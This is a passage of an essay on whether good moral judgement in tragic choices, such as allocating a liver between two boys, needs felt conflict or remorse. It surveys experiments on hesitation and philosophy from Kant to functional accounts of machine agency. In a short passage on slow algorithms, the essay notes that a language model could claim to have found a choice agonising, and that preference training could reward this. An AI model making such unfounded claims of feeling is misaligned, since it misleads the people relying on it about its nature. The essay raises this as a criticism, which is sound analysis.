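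Demaree-Cotton and Kahane quote soldiers whom Molendijk interviewed for a 2018 study. A Dutch veteran had carried fainting refugees to his compound in a wheelbarrow, knowing that the compound could not hold them all, and said that in such a position "you always do the wrong thing". A military nurse in Afghanistan obeyed an order to leave and had to remove a patient's oxygen mask and drip. He believed that he had made the best decision available, but he still felt guilty. Researchers call lasting harm of this kind moral injury and associate it with depression, anxiety and withdrawal from other people. The interviews show that moral residue can be severe even in people who think they chose correctly, but not whether the nurse's guilt was fitting. Anyone who tells him that it was should have a good reason, because hearing so may harm him.

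The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears. Conee would say the doctor need not feel guilty, but his view doesn't commit him to admiring a doctor who isn't sorry.

### Sparrow on remorse

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applies ideas of this kind to computers in "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021). He draws on Raimond Gaita, who sees remorse as the painful recognition of what it means to have wronged someone. Sparrow's two main claims are that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. The same advice about grief means more from a woman whose child has died than from a nineteen-year-old stranger, and a machine has not lived a life that could give its words this force.

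Peter Winch's 1965 discussion of Herman Melville's *Billy Budd* helps explain the first claim. Captain Vere decides that he must hang a sailor who has killed an officer but whom Vere regards as innocent before God. Winch said that he himself would have found this morally impossible, but he didn't conclude that Vere had decided wrongly. If Winch is right, no adviser could work out the answer for Vere, because part of what Vere has to discover is what he can do and live with.

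Remorse supports Sparrow's view because nobody can feel it on another person's behalf. A man who wronged his brother on a lawyer's advice can blame the lawyer, but he can't ask the lawyer to feel the remorse for him. It is less clear whether this is a fact about the decision or about the decider. Suppose a doctor and a computer choose the same boy, on the same evidence, and the choice turns out to be a terrible mistake. Only the doctor can feel remorse. That is a difference between the choosers, since the boys' claims and the seriousness of the mistake were the same in both cases. Remorse also comes afterwards, so it can't have improved the choice.

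Sparrow could reply that the ability to feel remorse affects how a person sees the choice beforehand. A doctor who knows she may have to live with having wronged a child understands the stakes in a way that a computer can't. On this reading the argument concerns the decision, but it assumes that such understanding requires feeling, which Semler disputes. If remorse concerns only the decider, the argument doesn't need that assumption, and it supports the conclusion in Sparrow's title, that machines can't be moral, but leaves open whether they can choose correctly.

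The claim that dilemmas are personal also fits some choices better than others. It is plausible for a son deciding whether to withdraw his mother's life support, since what he owes her depends on their history. But a hospital allocating livers wants its decisions to depend as little as possible on who makes them. A patient's parents would be right to complain if the result depended on which doctor was on duty and what she could live with.

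The argument doesn't require felt conflict either. A person can act with complete confidence and feel remorse ten years later, so a capacity for remorse doesn't imply any hesitation at the time.

### What observers infer from hesitation

People treat hesitation as evidence about character. Tetlock and colleagues studied how, starting from the idea of a sacred value, one that a community treats as too important to trade or even compare with ordinary goods. They argued that putting a price on a friendship, for example, disqualifies a person from being a friend. They predicted that the longer people contemplate a "taboo" trade-off, between a sacred value and money, the more outrage they will provoke, even if they finally refuse the money. In a "tragic" trade-off, between two sacred values, long thought shows respect for both. The reactions to Robert, the hospital director, fitted this theory.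 Finding the decision difficult reduced outrage when he was choosing between two boys and increased it when money was at stake.

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) propose a simpler account, comparing a decision to a tug-of-war between motives. A quick decision suggests that one side was much stronger, while a slow one suggests that the sides were nearly equal. A good choice should therefore look better when it is made quickly, and a bad choice should look worse.

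In their first experiment, 119 people in Berkeley read about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate deliberated for a long time. Half of the readers learned that both men handed the wallet in, and the other half that both kept the money. Readers thought better of Justin than of Nate when both men returned the money, and worse of him when both kept it. Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation of the gap between each reader's ratings of the two men.

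In the second experiment, 553 students each read one version of a story about Pamela, a poor mother. She is already suspicious of her wealthy employer's interest in her son when he offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. Accepting quickly rather than slowly lowered ratings of her character by roughly half a standard deviation. Refusing quickly raised them by only about a fifth of one, which was not statistically significant. Readers took a quick answer as a sign that she was certain, and from that certainty they inferred whether her wish to protect her son was stronger or weaker than her wish for money.

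Critcher and colleagues then re-ran part of Tetlock's experiment, because their account contradicted one of its results. They gave 181 Cornell University students the version in which Robert lets Johnny die and spends the money on other hospital needs. The students rated how much Robert deserved punishment on a nine-point scale, giving him 4.15 when he decided quickly and 3.39 when he decided slowly. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, in the opposite direction from Tetlock's. In another version, readers compared a director who decided quickly with one who decided slowly. They thought better of the quick one if both saved the boy, and of the slow one if both let him die.

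Both teams expect people to prefer a director who saves Johnny at once over one who has to think about it. They disagree only about a director who lets him die after long thought. In that case, the two newer results make Tetlock's look like an anomaly, as Critcher and colleagues suggest. However, their re-runs left out the choice between two boys. They also say that they assume a clear difference between the moral and the immoral option, and take no position on true dilemmas. These experiments therefore don't challenge Tetlock's finding that difficulty reduces outrage over a tragic choice, though that finding comes from a single story.

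### Difficulty in a sacrificial dilemma

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, studied reported difficulty in the Footbridge case. They first found that observers prefer people who refuse to push the man. In one study, 144 participants played a trust game for real money. Each player received a small sum and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent, and the partner could return some or none of it. Players sent 59 per cent of their money to a partner who had rejected sacrificing the man and 40 per cent to one who had endorsed it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

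The next study examined what observers dislike about people who would push the man. They may object to deciding by the number of lives saved, or they may think such a person lacks the normal aversion to killing. Reported difficulty can help separate these explanations, because someone who finds it very hard to endorse the sacrifice presumably feels the aversion. Each of 292 participants met one partner, who had endorsed or rejected the sacrifice and had found the judgement either very easy or very difficult.

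Participants rated a partner who endorsed the sacrifice as more moral, by 0.55 standard deviations, if that partner had found the judgement difficult. They rated this partner as somewhat more trustworthy (0.31), but not significantly so, and difficulty had no detectable effect on how much money they sent. When they ranked all four types of partner, they preferred those who rejected the sacrifice less strongly if the one who endorsed it had found it hard. So observers thought better of a person who struggled with the sacrifice, but the study doesn't show that they trusted that person more.

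FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. According to the entry, the replication confirmed that people place more trust in those who reject the sacrifice. The entry mentions no result about difficulty. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reports the same preference among 159 people in China, who invested an average of 6.89 tokens out of ten in a partner who rejected the sacrifice and 3.73 in one who endorsed it.

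Later work makes it doubtful that everyone reads such choices in the same way. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), 930 Americans played trust games with partners who had answered versions of one dilemma. Participants favoured partners who shared their own moral preference, deontological or utilitarian, and this mattered much more than the details of the dilemma. The relationship matters too. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 people, some of which compared helping a relative with helping a larger number of strangers. Participants preferred the person who put family first as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. Perhaps people also want a friend to agonise over them more than an official would, though these studies didn't vary how hard anyone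 found the choice.

### When hesitation counts for a person and when it counts against

Most of these results fit one rule. Hesitation suggests that the chooser gave weight to the option they rejected, so it counts in their favour if that option deserved weight and against them if it didn't. The slow thief gave some weight to returning the wallet, which was to his credit, while the slow honest man gave some weight to keeping it. The person who struggles before endorsing the sacrifice in Footbridge gives weight to the life of the man on the bridge. Robert's hesitation between two boys suggests he took both lives seriously, while his hesitation before saving Johnny suggests he was tempted by the money.

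Earlier experiments cited by Critcher and colleagues suggest that reluctance affects observers' judgements in the same way as delay. When a mother suggested that her child mow a neighbour's lawn, observers gave less praise to a child who helped grudgingly than to one who helped willingly. However, this was not a tragic choice, and the child had no good reason to be reluctant.

People who refuse to push the man are a problem for the rule. Five deaths surely deserve weight, so those who find it hard to refuse should be rated more favourably. In the 2016 study they were rated slightly less favourably, although the difference could have been due to chance. Observers who think killing is simply forbidden may see the struggle as temptation. This suggests that the rule depends on what observers think deserves weight, which may differ from what actually deserves it.

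Hesitating helps the doctor's reputation only if the boys' claims are close in strength. If one boy will die within days and the other can safely wait a year, a long delay would make people wonder what she was weighing and whether the other boy's father was a factor.

The experiments also don't test what Williams and Hursthouse defend. Most of them vary how long a person takes or how difficult the person finds the choice, and observers seem to infer uncertainty or mixed motives. None describes someone who decides at once and grieves afterwards. Critcher and colleagues asked how emotional and impulsive the two men with the wallets seemed. Readers thought slow Nate was less calm than quick Justin, but this had no effect on their view of either man's character. This is weak evidence about tragic choices, since nobody expects a person to grieve over a wallet, but it suggests that people can judge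 someone's character from a delay without caring how that person felt.

### Whether the signal survives faking

A signal is evidence of a quality only if people with that quality send it more often than people without it. Suppose half of all doctors care about the patients they pass over, and that 80 per cent of the caring doctors hesitate but only 20 per cent of the others do. Someone who sees a doctor hesitate can be 80 per cent confident that she cares. If the indifferent doctors learn that families like hesitation and begin to hesitate as often as the caring ones, the observer's confidence falls back to 50 per cent.

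People adjust their moral choices to an audience. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe studies in which participants rejected sacrifices more often when they believed others were watching, or that the experimenter was assessing their emotional competence. An audience can also prompt people to ask what kind of person they want to be, so the change need not be deceit. Either way, the observers' presence changes the behaviour they see. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane also suggest that people may sometimes delay an answer just to show that they take a dilemma seriously.

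Some of the signals that people rely on may always have been poor. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports on a variant of Footbridge in which a switch drops the man through a trapdoor. Players in a trust game expected people who rejected the sacrifice to be more trustworthy than people who accepted it, but those who rejected it turned out to be no more trustworthy. These experiments did not include a comparable test of whether hesitation signals trustworthiness.

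An institution can also present a choice as harder or nobler than it was. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone describes it as tragic or routine. A hospital director who refused a child surgery to save money could say he had agonised over choosing between this child and others the money would help. This might be true, but the family would have to check the hospital's accounts to find out.

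Hesitation loses its value as evidence when people fake it, and faking is easiest when hesitating takes no effort. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can be useful signals because their signs, such as blushing, are hard to produce at will. It is easy to say "this was very difficult", which is roughly all that participants in the 2016 study learned about their partners. Conduct over months is a better guide, because an indifferent doctor would soon stop visiting the second boy's family or spending her evenings recruiting donors.

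Regret has value beyond its use as evidence. If Williams is right, regret is fitting even when nobody sees it, as the lorry driver's would be if he lived alone. A faked feeling then also fails because it gives the family a performance instead of what the doctor owed them.

### Slow algorithms

People seem to interpret delay differently when it comes from a machine. Emir Efendić, Philippe van de Calseyde and Anthony Evans tested this in seven studies with 1,928 participants, reported in "Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions" (2020). Participants thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones when humans made them, but less accurate when algorithms did. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but effort seemed worthwhile for a person because they expected prediction to be difficult for people, whereas they expected it to be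 easy for an algorithm.

These were forecasts, not moral choices, so the result may not apply to the liver case. People might forgive a slow computer if they thought it was rechecking the files. They would have less reason to see the delay as evidence of concern, because the tug-of-war explanation requires competing motives, and a program that applies a fixed order of priority has none. Its speed depends mainly on the hardware and the amount of data. The UK's liver-ranking program takes no longer to separate two patients whose scores differ in the fifth decimal place than two whose scores differ by years, and it would pause over the close pair only if a programmer had written in a pause.

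A language model can easily write that it found the choice between the boys agonising. If users prefer such answers, training on their preferences will make them more common, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to the words. A hospital can convey more honestly that a choice was close by showing the two scores and the margin of error. The parents would then know that their son's claim was nearly as strong as the other boy's, without being led to think that the computer felt regret.

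## The view that good judgement needs no felt conflict

Many philosophers think that a person can choose well without feeling torn, and some think that a judge needs no feelings at all. The doctor may be calm because she cares about both boys and knows what to do, whereas people usually assume that the computer is calm because it cares about neither. Defending her calm is therefore not enough to defend the computer. Readers often take Immanuel Kant to have defended both views.

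### Kant's philanthropist

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks what gives an action moral worth, or makes it deserve esteem. He describes a philanthropist who helps people out of sympathy and because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thinks this man deserves praise and encouragement, but that his help has no moral worth, because it comes from a temperament he happens to have. Kant then imagines the man so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, though he can still relieve them. When he forces himself out of this numbness and helps simply because it is his duty, Kant says, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

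Kant objected that sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. In 1981, the American Kant scholar Barbara Herman gave the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. The person feels for the stranger, who is a thief, and helps him carry it. Someone moved only by sympathy responds to the struggle regardless of who is struggling or why, while a person who acts from duty also cares whether helping is right.

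This gives the numb transplant surgeon a defence. If she reads both files carefully because she owes each boy a fair hearing, her lack of sympathy does not reduce the moral worth of what she does. Kant also gives her a reason not to feel torn. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he denies that two duties can conflict. The grounds of duty can conflict, but only the stronger ground binds. If the first boy's claim is stronger, she has no duty to give the liver to the second, so she breaks no duty by refusing him. Bernard Williams disagreed and thought the losing claim still applies.

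The best objection to using Kant to defend unfeeling judgement is that he thought acting from duty involves a feeling. He defines duty as the necessity of acting from respect for the moral law, and he says that respect is a feeling, although reason produces it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he adds that the moral law humbles a person's self-conceit, and that this hurts. He later wrote that someone with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead, and that people should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because going there cultivates sympathy. So the grieving philanthropist who has lost his sympathy still feels the respect that moves him to help.

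Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, says that artificial systems can't strictly be moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. The lack of conflicting inclinations can't be decisive, since Kant thought that a perfectly good will, such as God's, would have none either. The lack of a will matters more, because Kant's agent acts on principles that she accepts as her own, while the UK's liver-ranking program applies an order of priority that a committee wrote. Misselhorn places more capable systems, which can recognise morally relevant facts and base decisions on them, somewhere between a person who acts from duty and Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business.

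### Virtue without a struggle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts the virtuous person, who is not torn because her desires agree with her reason, with one who is merely self-controlled. Suppose the older boy's father offers two doctors an envelope of cash. One thinks about her mortgage and is sorely tempted before she refuses, while the other refuses without being tempted. Both do the right thing, but Aristotle thinks the untempted doctor has the better character.

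John McDowell, a South African philosopher, explained this lack of struggle in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). He argued that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, the requirement silences competing reasons instead of outweighing them. If honesty merely outweighed the money, a large enough sum might change the doctor's decision, but for a virtuous doctor the money doesn't count as a reason at all. She need not be indifferent to money or unaware of what it could buy. McDowell thought that a temperate person could vividly appreciate the pleasure she was giving up without feeling drawn to it.

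Observers seem to share some of this view, since they preferred the man who returned the wallet without hesitating. But silencing is much more plausible for temptations than for dilemmas. The second boy's need for a liver is not a temptation. If a doctor said it had stopped being a reason once she saw she should save the first boy, she would seem to have misunderstood it. If another liver arrived an hour later, she would have to consider him for it at once. McDowell could say that his need becomes a reason again when the situation changes, but it is simpler to say that it was a reason all along and she could not act on it.

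Aristotle thinks that virtue concerns feelings as well as actions, and that a good person feels fear, anger and pity at the right times and towards the right people. He considers someone who never gets angry, even at things that deserve it, a fool. His account of courage also allows a person to feel pain without wavering. A brave man facing death is pained by it, and more so the better his life has been, because he knows what he is losing. The soldier who has to leave injured civilians behind is in a similar position. This account also helps explain how Hursthouse could draw on Aristotle and expect regret after a tragic choice.

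Neither the liver-ranking program nor the untempted doctor would be swayed by the father's bribe, but Aristotle would credit only the doctor. The program is no more honest than a locked medicine cabinet, which cannot be bribed either. For Aristotle, virtue consists partly in having desires shaped by training, so a system with no desires is neither virtuous nor self-controlled.

Perhaps few people are calm enough to feel no conflict. Curzer (2023) argues that virtue ethicists should stop using ideals of character that people can approximate but never reach, and that setting them as goals does harm. If nobody is wholly free from temptation, a hospital that insists on an untempted doctor will never appoint one. It would do better to value the doctor who thinks about her mortgage but hands back the bribe.

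### Sympathy and the waiting list

Kant worried that sympathy would lead people to help the wrong person. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues produced this kind of effect in a study reported in "Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism" (1995). Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. The experimenters told some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to listen objectively. None of them knew that Sheri was invented.

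All the participants could then move Sheri into the group that would get help immediately. They knew that if they did, children above her on the list, who had a greater need, less time to live or an earlier application, would have to wait longer. Of the participants who had listened objectively, 33 per cent moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined her feelings. With only about thirty people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

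In another experiment in the same paper, participants decided which of two strangers would get the better task, and those who felt empathy for one of them were more likely to favour that person. Yet those who did so agreed with the other participants that such favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy seems to have changed their decisions but not their moral judgement. If so, the experiments are stronger evidence that feeling affects people's conduct than that it clouds their view of right and wrong.

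These findings are even weaker as evidence against the value of feeling conflicted. The participants who imagined Sheri's feelings heard no interviews with the other children, so they sympathised only with her. Someone who had listened to every child on the list would have felt far more conflict and might have been less willing to move any of them ahead. Batson and his colleagues did not test this. Their result supports rules that stop a doctor from favouring the boy whose mother she met in the corridor, but it is also consistent with the view that she should have met the other child's mother too.

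### The dispassionate observer

The American philosopher Roderick Firth built impartiality into the meaning of moral words. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), he proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. Firth gave this observer six features:

1. It knows every fact, apart from moral facts.
2. It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine and use all these facts at once.
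3. It is disinterested, so it does not favour anyone merely because of who they are.
4. It is dispassionate.
5. It is consistent.
6. In other respects it is a normal human being.

Firth considered adding love and compassion to the list and decided not to. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes him as saying that these virtues may make someone a better person without making them a better judge. They are useful to a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to go with them. A compassionate doctor may learn more about how the boys are suffering because she sits with them, but Firth's observer would already know.

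This comes closer to unfeeling judgement than anything in Kant or Aristotle, but it still leaves feeling a large role. An observer that can imagine everything must be able to imagine what the illness is like for each boy and what his death would be like for his parents. It therefore needs complete knowledge of feeling, which Véliz would say is impossible for anything that has never felt pain. Firth also used "dispassionate" more narrowly than most people do, to mean without emotions directed at particular individuals as such, including jealousy and personal hatred. Sorrow that any child should die is not obviously such an emotion.

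The ideal observer must also react to the facts. As Kawall explains, theories like Firth's hold that an act is right because such an observer would favour it. It is hard to see why something that knew every fact and cared about nothing would favour saving either boy, or object if the surgeon threw the liver away. To solve this, Campbell makes the observer benevolent, caring impartially about the welfare of every conscious creature. In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, Kawall instead proposes that an act is right if a fully informed, unimpaired and virtuous observer would judge it right. If Aristotle is right that virtue involves feelings, this observer has them too.

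Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects instead that Firth's observer is so far removed from human sensibilities that we can't tell how it would react or why its reactions should bind us. He prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and economist. Smith thought that people build up this figure in imagination from long experience of judging others and being judged. The spectator approves of a person's reaction when it matches what the spectator feels when it imagines being in that person's situation, and it considers everyone's perspective without privileging its own. It is fair because it sympathises with everyone concerned, so it would have considered the perspective of every child on Sheri's list.

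### The artificial moral advisor

No human being meets Firth's conditions, but Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) have proposed software that would come closer. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* starts from the ways people fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may still drop a paper cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents go.

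Their advisor would work roughly like this. The user tells the software which values matter to her, or answers questions from which it infers them. The software gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well each fits her values. She then decides what to do. Programmers, with help from moral experts, would add filters to stop the software from advising anyone to steal or kill.

The advisor differs from Firth's observer in that its advice depends on the user. The advice is only that if these are her principles, this is what she ought to do. One reason for this design is to respect her autonomy. The other is practical. Firth's observer can take in every fact, but software needs a criterion for which facts to look for, and the user's values supply it. If a doctor cared only about years of life gained, the software would search for different facts, and might recommend a different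 boy, than if she also cared about time on the waiting list.

Giubilini and Savulescu make the advisor dispassionate because they think that what matters about emotion is its function. Emotion roughly substitutes for calculations that people have no time to make, and it draws their attention to morally important features of a situation. They argue that software could do both with less bias. Disgust, for example, may alert people to antisocial behaviour, but it also leads some of them to condemn homosexuality.

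They concede that emotion has two further roles. If Hume was right, approving of an act is itself an emotional attitude, so the user would need feelings to endorse the advice, and she would also need them to act on it. They are therefore proposing an unfeeling advisor for a person who has feelings. The advisor could even recommend emotions, such as compassion in the presence of suffering. It might tell the doctor that she ought to grieve for the second boy, and Williams could fully agree.

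The proposal assumes that the user has values for the software to apply. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people have no single stable set of values. People's values shift with experience and situation, and often conflict. For example, a rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful part of moral thinking that a fixed list of principles would remove. The interviews about kidney allocation also suggest that values shift, since some people changed their minds partway through.

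Giubilini and Savulescu do expect users to revise their principles. Someone who told the advisor she was a utilitarian might learn that she should give away most of her income, and then doubt that she was one. But this depends on her noticing that the advice feels wrong. Being torn can be a sign that a person cares about something she left off her list. A doctor who keeps returning to the second boy's file after the software has ranked him lower may be sentimental, or she may have realised that his earlier failed transplant matters to her. She would not have found this out if she had simply accepted the ranking. Liu and colleagues warn that people who rely on such advice may lose the skill of working things out for themselves.

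A more modest use of software avoids some of these difficulties. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a method for reducing ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, with kidney allocation as the test case. These faults are all distinct from feeling. A tired doctor who has overlooked a blood test needs someone or something to point it out, whether or not she is upset.

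### Judging a system by what it can do

Functional accounts of moral agency go further, because they would let some machines count as moral agents in their own right. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave a well-known one in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). In their view, an agent must be interactive (it and its environment can affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change its own rules in response to experience). It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders require no feelings or other mental states, and call the result "mind-less morality".

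These conditions admit many systems but exclude some that make grave decisions. The UK's liver-ranking program affects who lives, but it can't rewrite its own order of priority, so it appears to fail the test of adaptability. A simpler program that learned from experience which messages to block could pass. Floridi and Sanders soften the consequences by separating moral agency from responsibility, so on their view people can correct or delete a harmful program without blaming it. Semler, whose own account of agency without consciousness requires beliefs and an understanding of morality, calls criteria like theirs highly revisionary.

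Misselhorn requires more. She starts from the idea, which goes back to Hume, that a reason for acting combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something. Her simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird. An ordinary one sucks it up, but engineers have worked on a prototype that takes animals' lives into account. On Misselhorn's view, such a machine could have one state that works like a belief that there is a ladybird ahead and another that works like a wish to spare it. She calls these states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires because they involve no experience. She counts a system that can use them to respond to moral considerations as a functional moral agent, though not a full one, and she does not think it is responsible for what it does.

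An account of this kind can accept that conflict is useful. If feeling torn makes a doctor slow down, look for a third option and ask a colleague, a machine could do the same when two quasi-desires conflicted. Functionally, it would matter whether the machine did these things in the right cases, but not whether doing them hurt.

Misselhorn also discusses the claim that machines could be morally better than people because distress, irrational impulses and self-interest do not affect them. She replies that this idealises machines, which have biases of their own. Suppose past doctors gave too many livers to children whose parents complained loudest. A program that learned from those decisions could keep favouring such children, even though it felt none of the sympathy or irritation that led the doctors to do so.

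The main objection to functional accounts is that a system may pass the test but lack what the test was meant to detect. The American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Similarly, a machine might explain why both boys' claims matter without understanding that they do. A functionalist can reply that the test was too easy and make it harder, but the critic can always ask for one more ability. Once the test covers everything a caring doctor's feelings lead her to do, the critic can ask only for the feeling itself, which returns the two sides to the dispute between Véliz and Semler.

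Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe try to avoid this dispute in "A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency" (2020). They contrast the standard view, which requires consciousness, with the functionalist one, and suggest asking instead how far people should involve machines in practices that normally depend on moral agents. A hospital could then decide who must answer for a bad allocation without first settling whether the computer is a moral agent. On the practical question, Misselhorn thinks artificial systems should not make life-and-death decisions about human beings, even if they are functional moral agents.

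### Calm judges and unfeeling judges

Functional accounts are the only ones discussed here that directly support judgement by something that feels nothing. Kant's agent feels respect and Aristotle's has well-trained desires, so both philosophers can defend a doctor who is not torn, but neither supports a chooser without feelings. Firth is harder to place because his observer needs no compassion but must know what the illness is like for each boy and favour something in the light of that knowledge. A machine could take the observer's place only if such knowing and favouring are possible without experience. The experiment with Sheri gives weaker support, because it counts against sympathy for one child at the expense of the rest and would equally support a judge who felt a great deal for all of them.

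The argument that good judgement needs no felt conflict is weakest in the cases where people most expect anguish. Aristotle's virtuous person is calm about bribes, though Aristotle allows that a real loss may pain her. Kant gives a reason to be calm about the second boy, since he holds that the weaker claim does not bind. But if the boys are equally sick and have waited equally long, neither claim is weaker, and Kant does not say what the doctor should do or how she should feel about doing it.

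## Whether human moral judgement depends on emotion and conflict

Both sides in the dispute over emotion appeal to evidence about how people actually judge. Much of this evidence comes from tests of the dual-process theory proposed by Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher. According to the theory, people reach deontological judgements mainly through quick emotional reactions and utilitarian ones mainly through slower, controlled reasoning. On this account, someone who decides to push the man in Footbridge must overrule an emotional reaction against it.

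### Greene's brain scans

Greene and four colleagues first tested the idea in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). They proposed that most people would divert the trolley but not push the man because the thought of pushing a man to his death arouses more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch. Another explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means, but a variant of the case counts against this. In the variant, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will kill them unless one person's body stops it. Most people still think it acceptable to turn the trolley, although this also uses someone as a means.

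In each of two experiments, nine people judged sixty dilemmas while a scanner tracked blood oxygen in the brain, a rough guide to which areas are active. Some were "personal", such as pushing the man or throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Others were "impersonal", such as diverting the trolley or keeping the money in a lost wallet. The rest were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory.

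It is less clear that emotion explains the difference. One of the areas, the angular gyrus, is in a part of the brain that is also active when people think about what others believe or intend. A person who imagines standing behind a stranger on a bridge may be thinking about the stranger's mind as well as feeling horror. The dilemmas were also poorly matched. Stealing one person's organs to save five differs from voting for a harmful policy in many ways besides how personal it is. Greene and his colleagues called their distinction a "first cut" and said their conclusion was descriptive, not a claim about which judgements are right.

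Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) then compared hard and easy personal dilemmas in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*. In a hard one, enemy soldiers are searching a house where villagers are hiding, and a parent can keep a crying baby quiet only by smothering it. In an easy one, a teenage mother considers killing a newborn she does not want. The hard cases produced more activity in areas that researchers associate with reasoning and self-control, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the front of the brain. Several frontal and parietal areas were also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer. This is what one would expect if reasoning had to overcome an emotional reaction.

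However, the same activity might come from weighing two options that are close in value, whichever one is chosen. *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* proposes an explanation of this kind and cites an experiment in which electrical disruption of this region made people more generous with money. If the region restrained selfish impulses, disrupting it should have made them less generous.

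### Slow answers and balanced options

The 2001 study also timed people's answers. Greene and his colleagues predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would be slow to answer, because they would be going against their feelings. They compared this to the delay when people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the personal dilemmas, people took longer to say "appropriate" than "inappropriate". The other dilemmas showed no such difference.

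In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed these response times and found that a few dilemmas produced the effect. Almost everyone immediately rejects some of the proposed acts, such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. These quick refusals lower the average time for answering "inappropriate", even if refusing is no quicker than agreeing in cases like Footbridge.

In *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* (2013), Koop found the same problem in a study of 91 students. Across all the personal dilemmas, utilitarian answers took 4.22 seconds on average and deontological answers took 3.60. When Koop dropped the dilemmas in which 5 per cent of people or fewer endorsed the act, the averages were 4.21 and 4.17 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted that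 McGuire's team had overturned his reading of the original times, but argued that other evidence still supported the theory.

Koop also recorded how the students moved a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to "yes" or "no" in the top corners. If people feel an immediate "no" and then reason their way to "yes", the pointer should start towards "no" and turn back. The pointer did not move as predicted in this experiment or in a second one with more carefully written dilemmas. If the students had changed their minds before touching the mouse, those who gave utilitarian answers should have waited longer before moving it, but they did not. Koop concludes that emotion and deliberation may work at the same time, or that people may weigh moral considerations much as they weigh the features of any other choice.

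People are usually slow to give an answer that is unusual for them. Someone who nearly always refuses to kill will take a long time over the one case in which she agrees, and this will make utilitarian answers look slow. To correct for this, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay (2017) estimated how long each answer takes when a person is equally likely to give either. Across 26 datasets, they found essentially no difference in time between utilitarian answers and the alternative. People who tended to give utilitarian answers were slower in general, whichever answer they gave.

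Baron and Gürçay propose instead that conflict depends on how evenly the options are balanced for a particular person. Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, tested this with samples of 100, 80 and 284 people. All of their dilemmas involved killing someone at close quarters, but the case for doing so varied. In the dilemma with the weakest case, the death would save five people. In others, it would save 100,000, or the victim was threatening to kill five people, or he was going to die anyway. Participants judged how right or wrong the killing would be and then rated how conflicted they had felt.

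Participants felt most conflicted when the case for killing was intermediate and least conflicted when it was strongest. They also felt somewhat less conflicted when it was weakest than when it was intermediate, but that difference could have been due to chance. Rosas and colleagues argue that a fixed emotional alarm competing with a fixed calculation would have produced about the same conflict in every case, since all of them involved killing by hand and saving more lives.

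The second study also timed the answers. Response times did not rise and fall with reported conflict, contrary to what the balance explanation predicts. How long a person takes to answer may therefore be a poor guide to how torn they feel, even though observers treat it as evidence.

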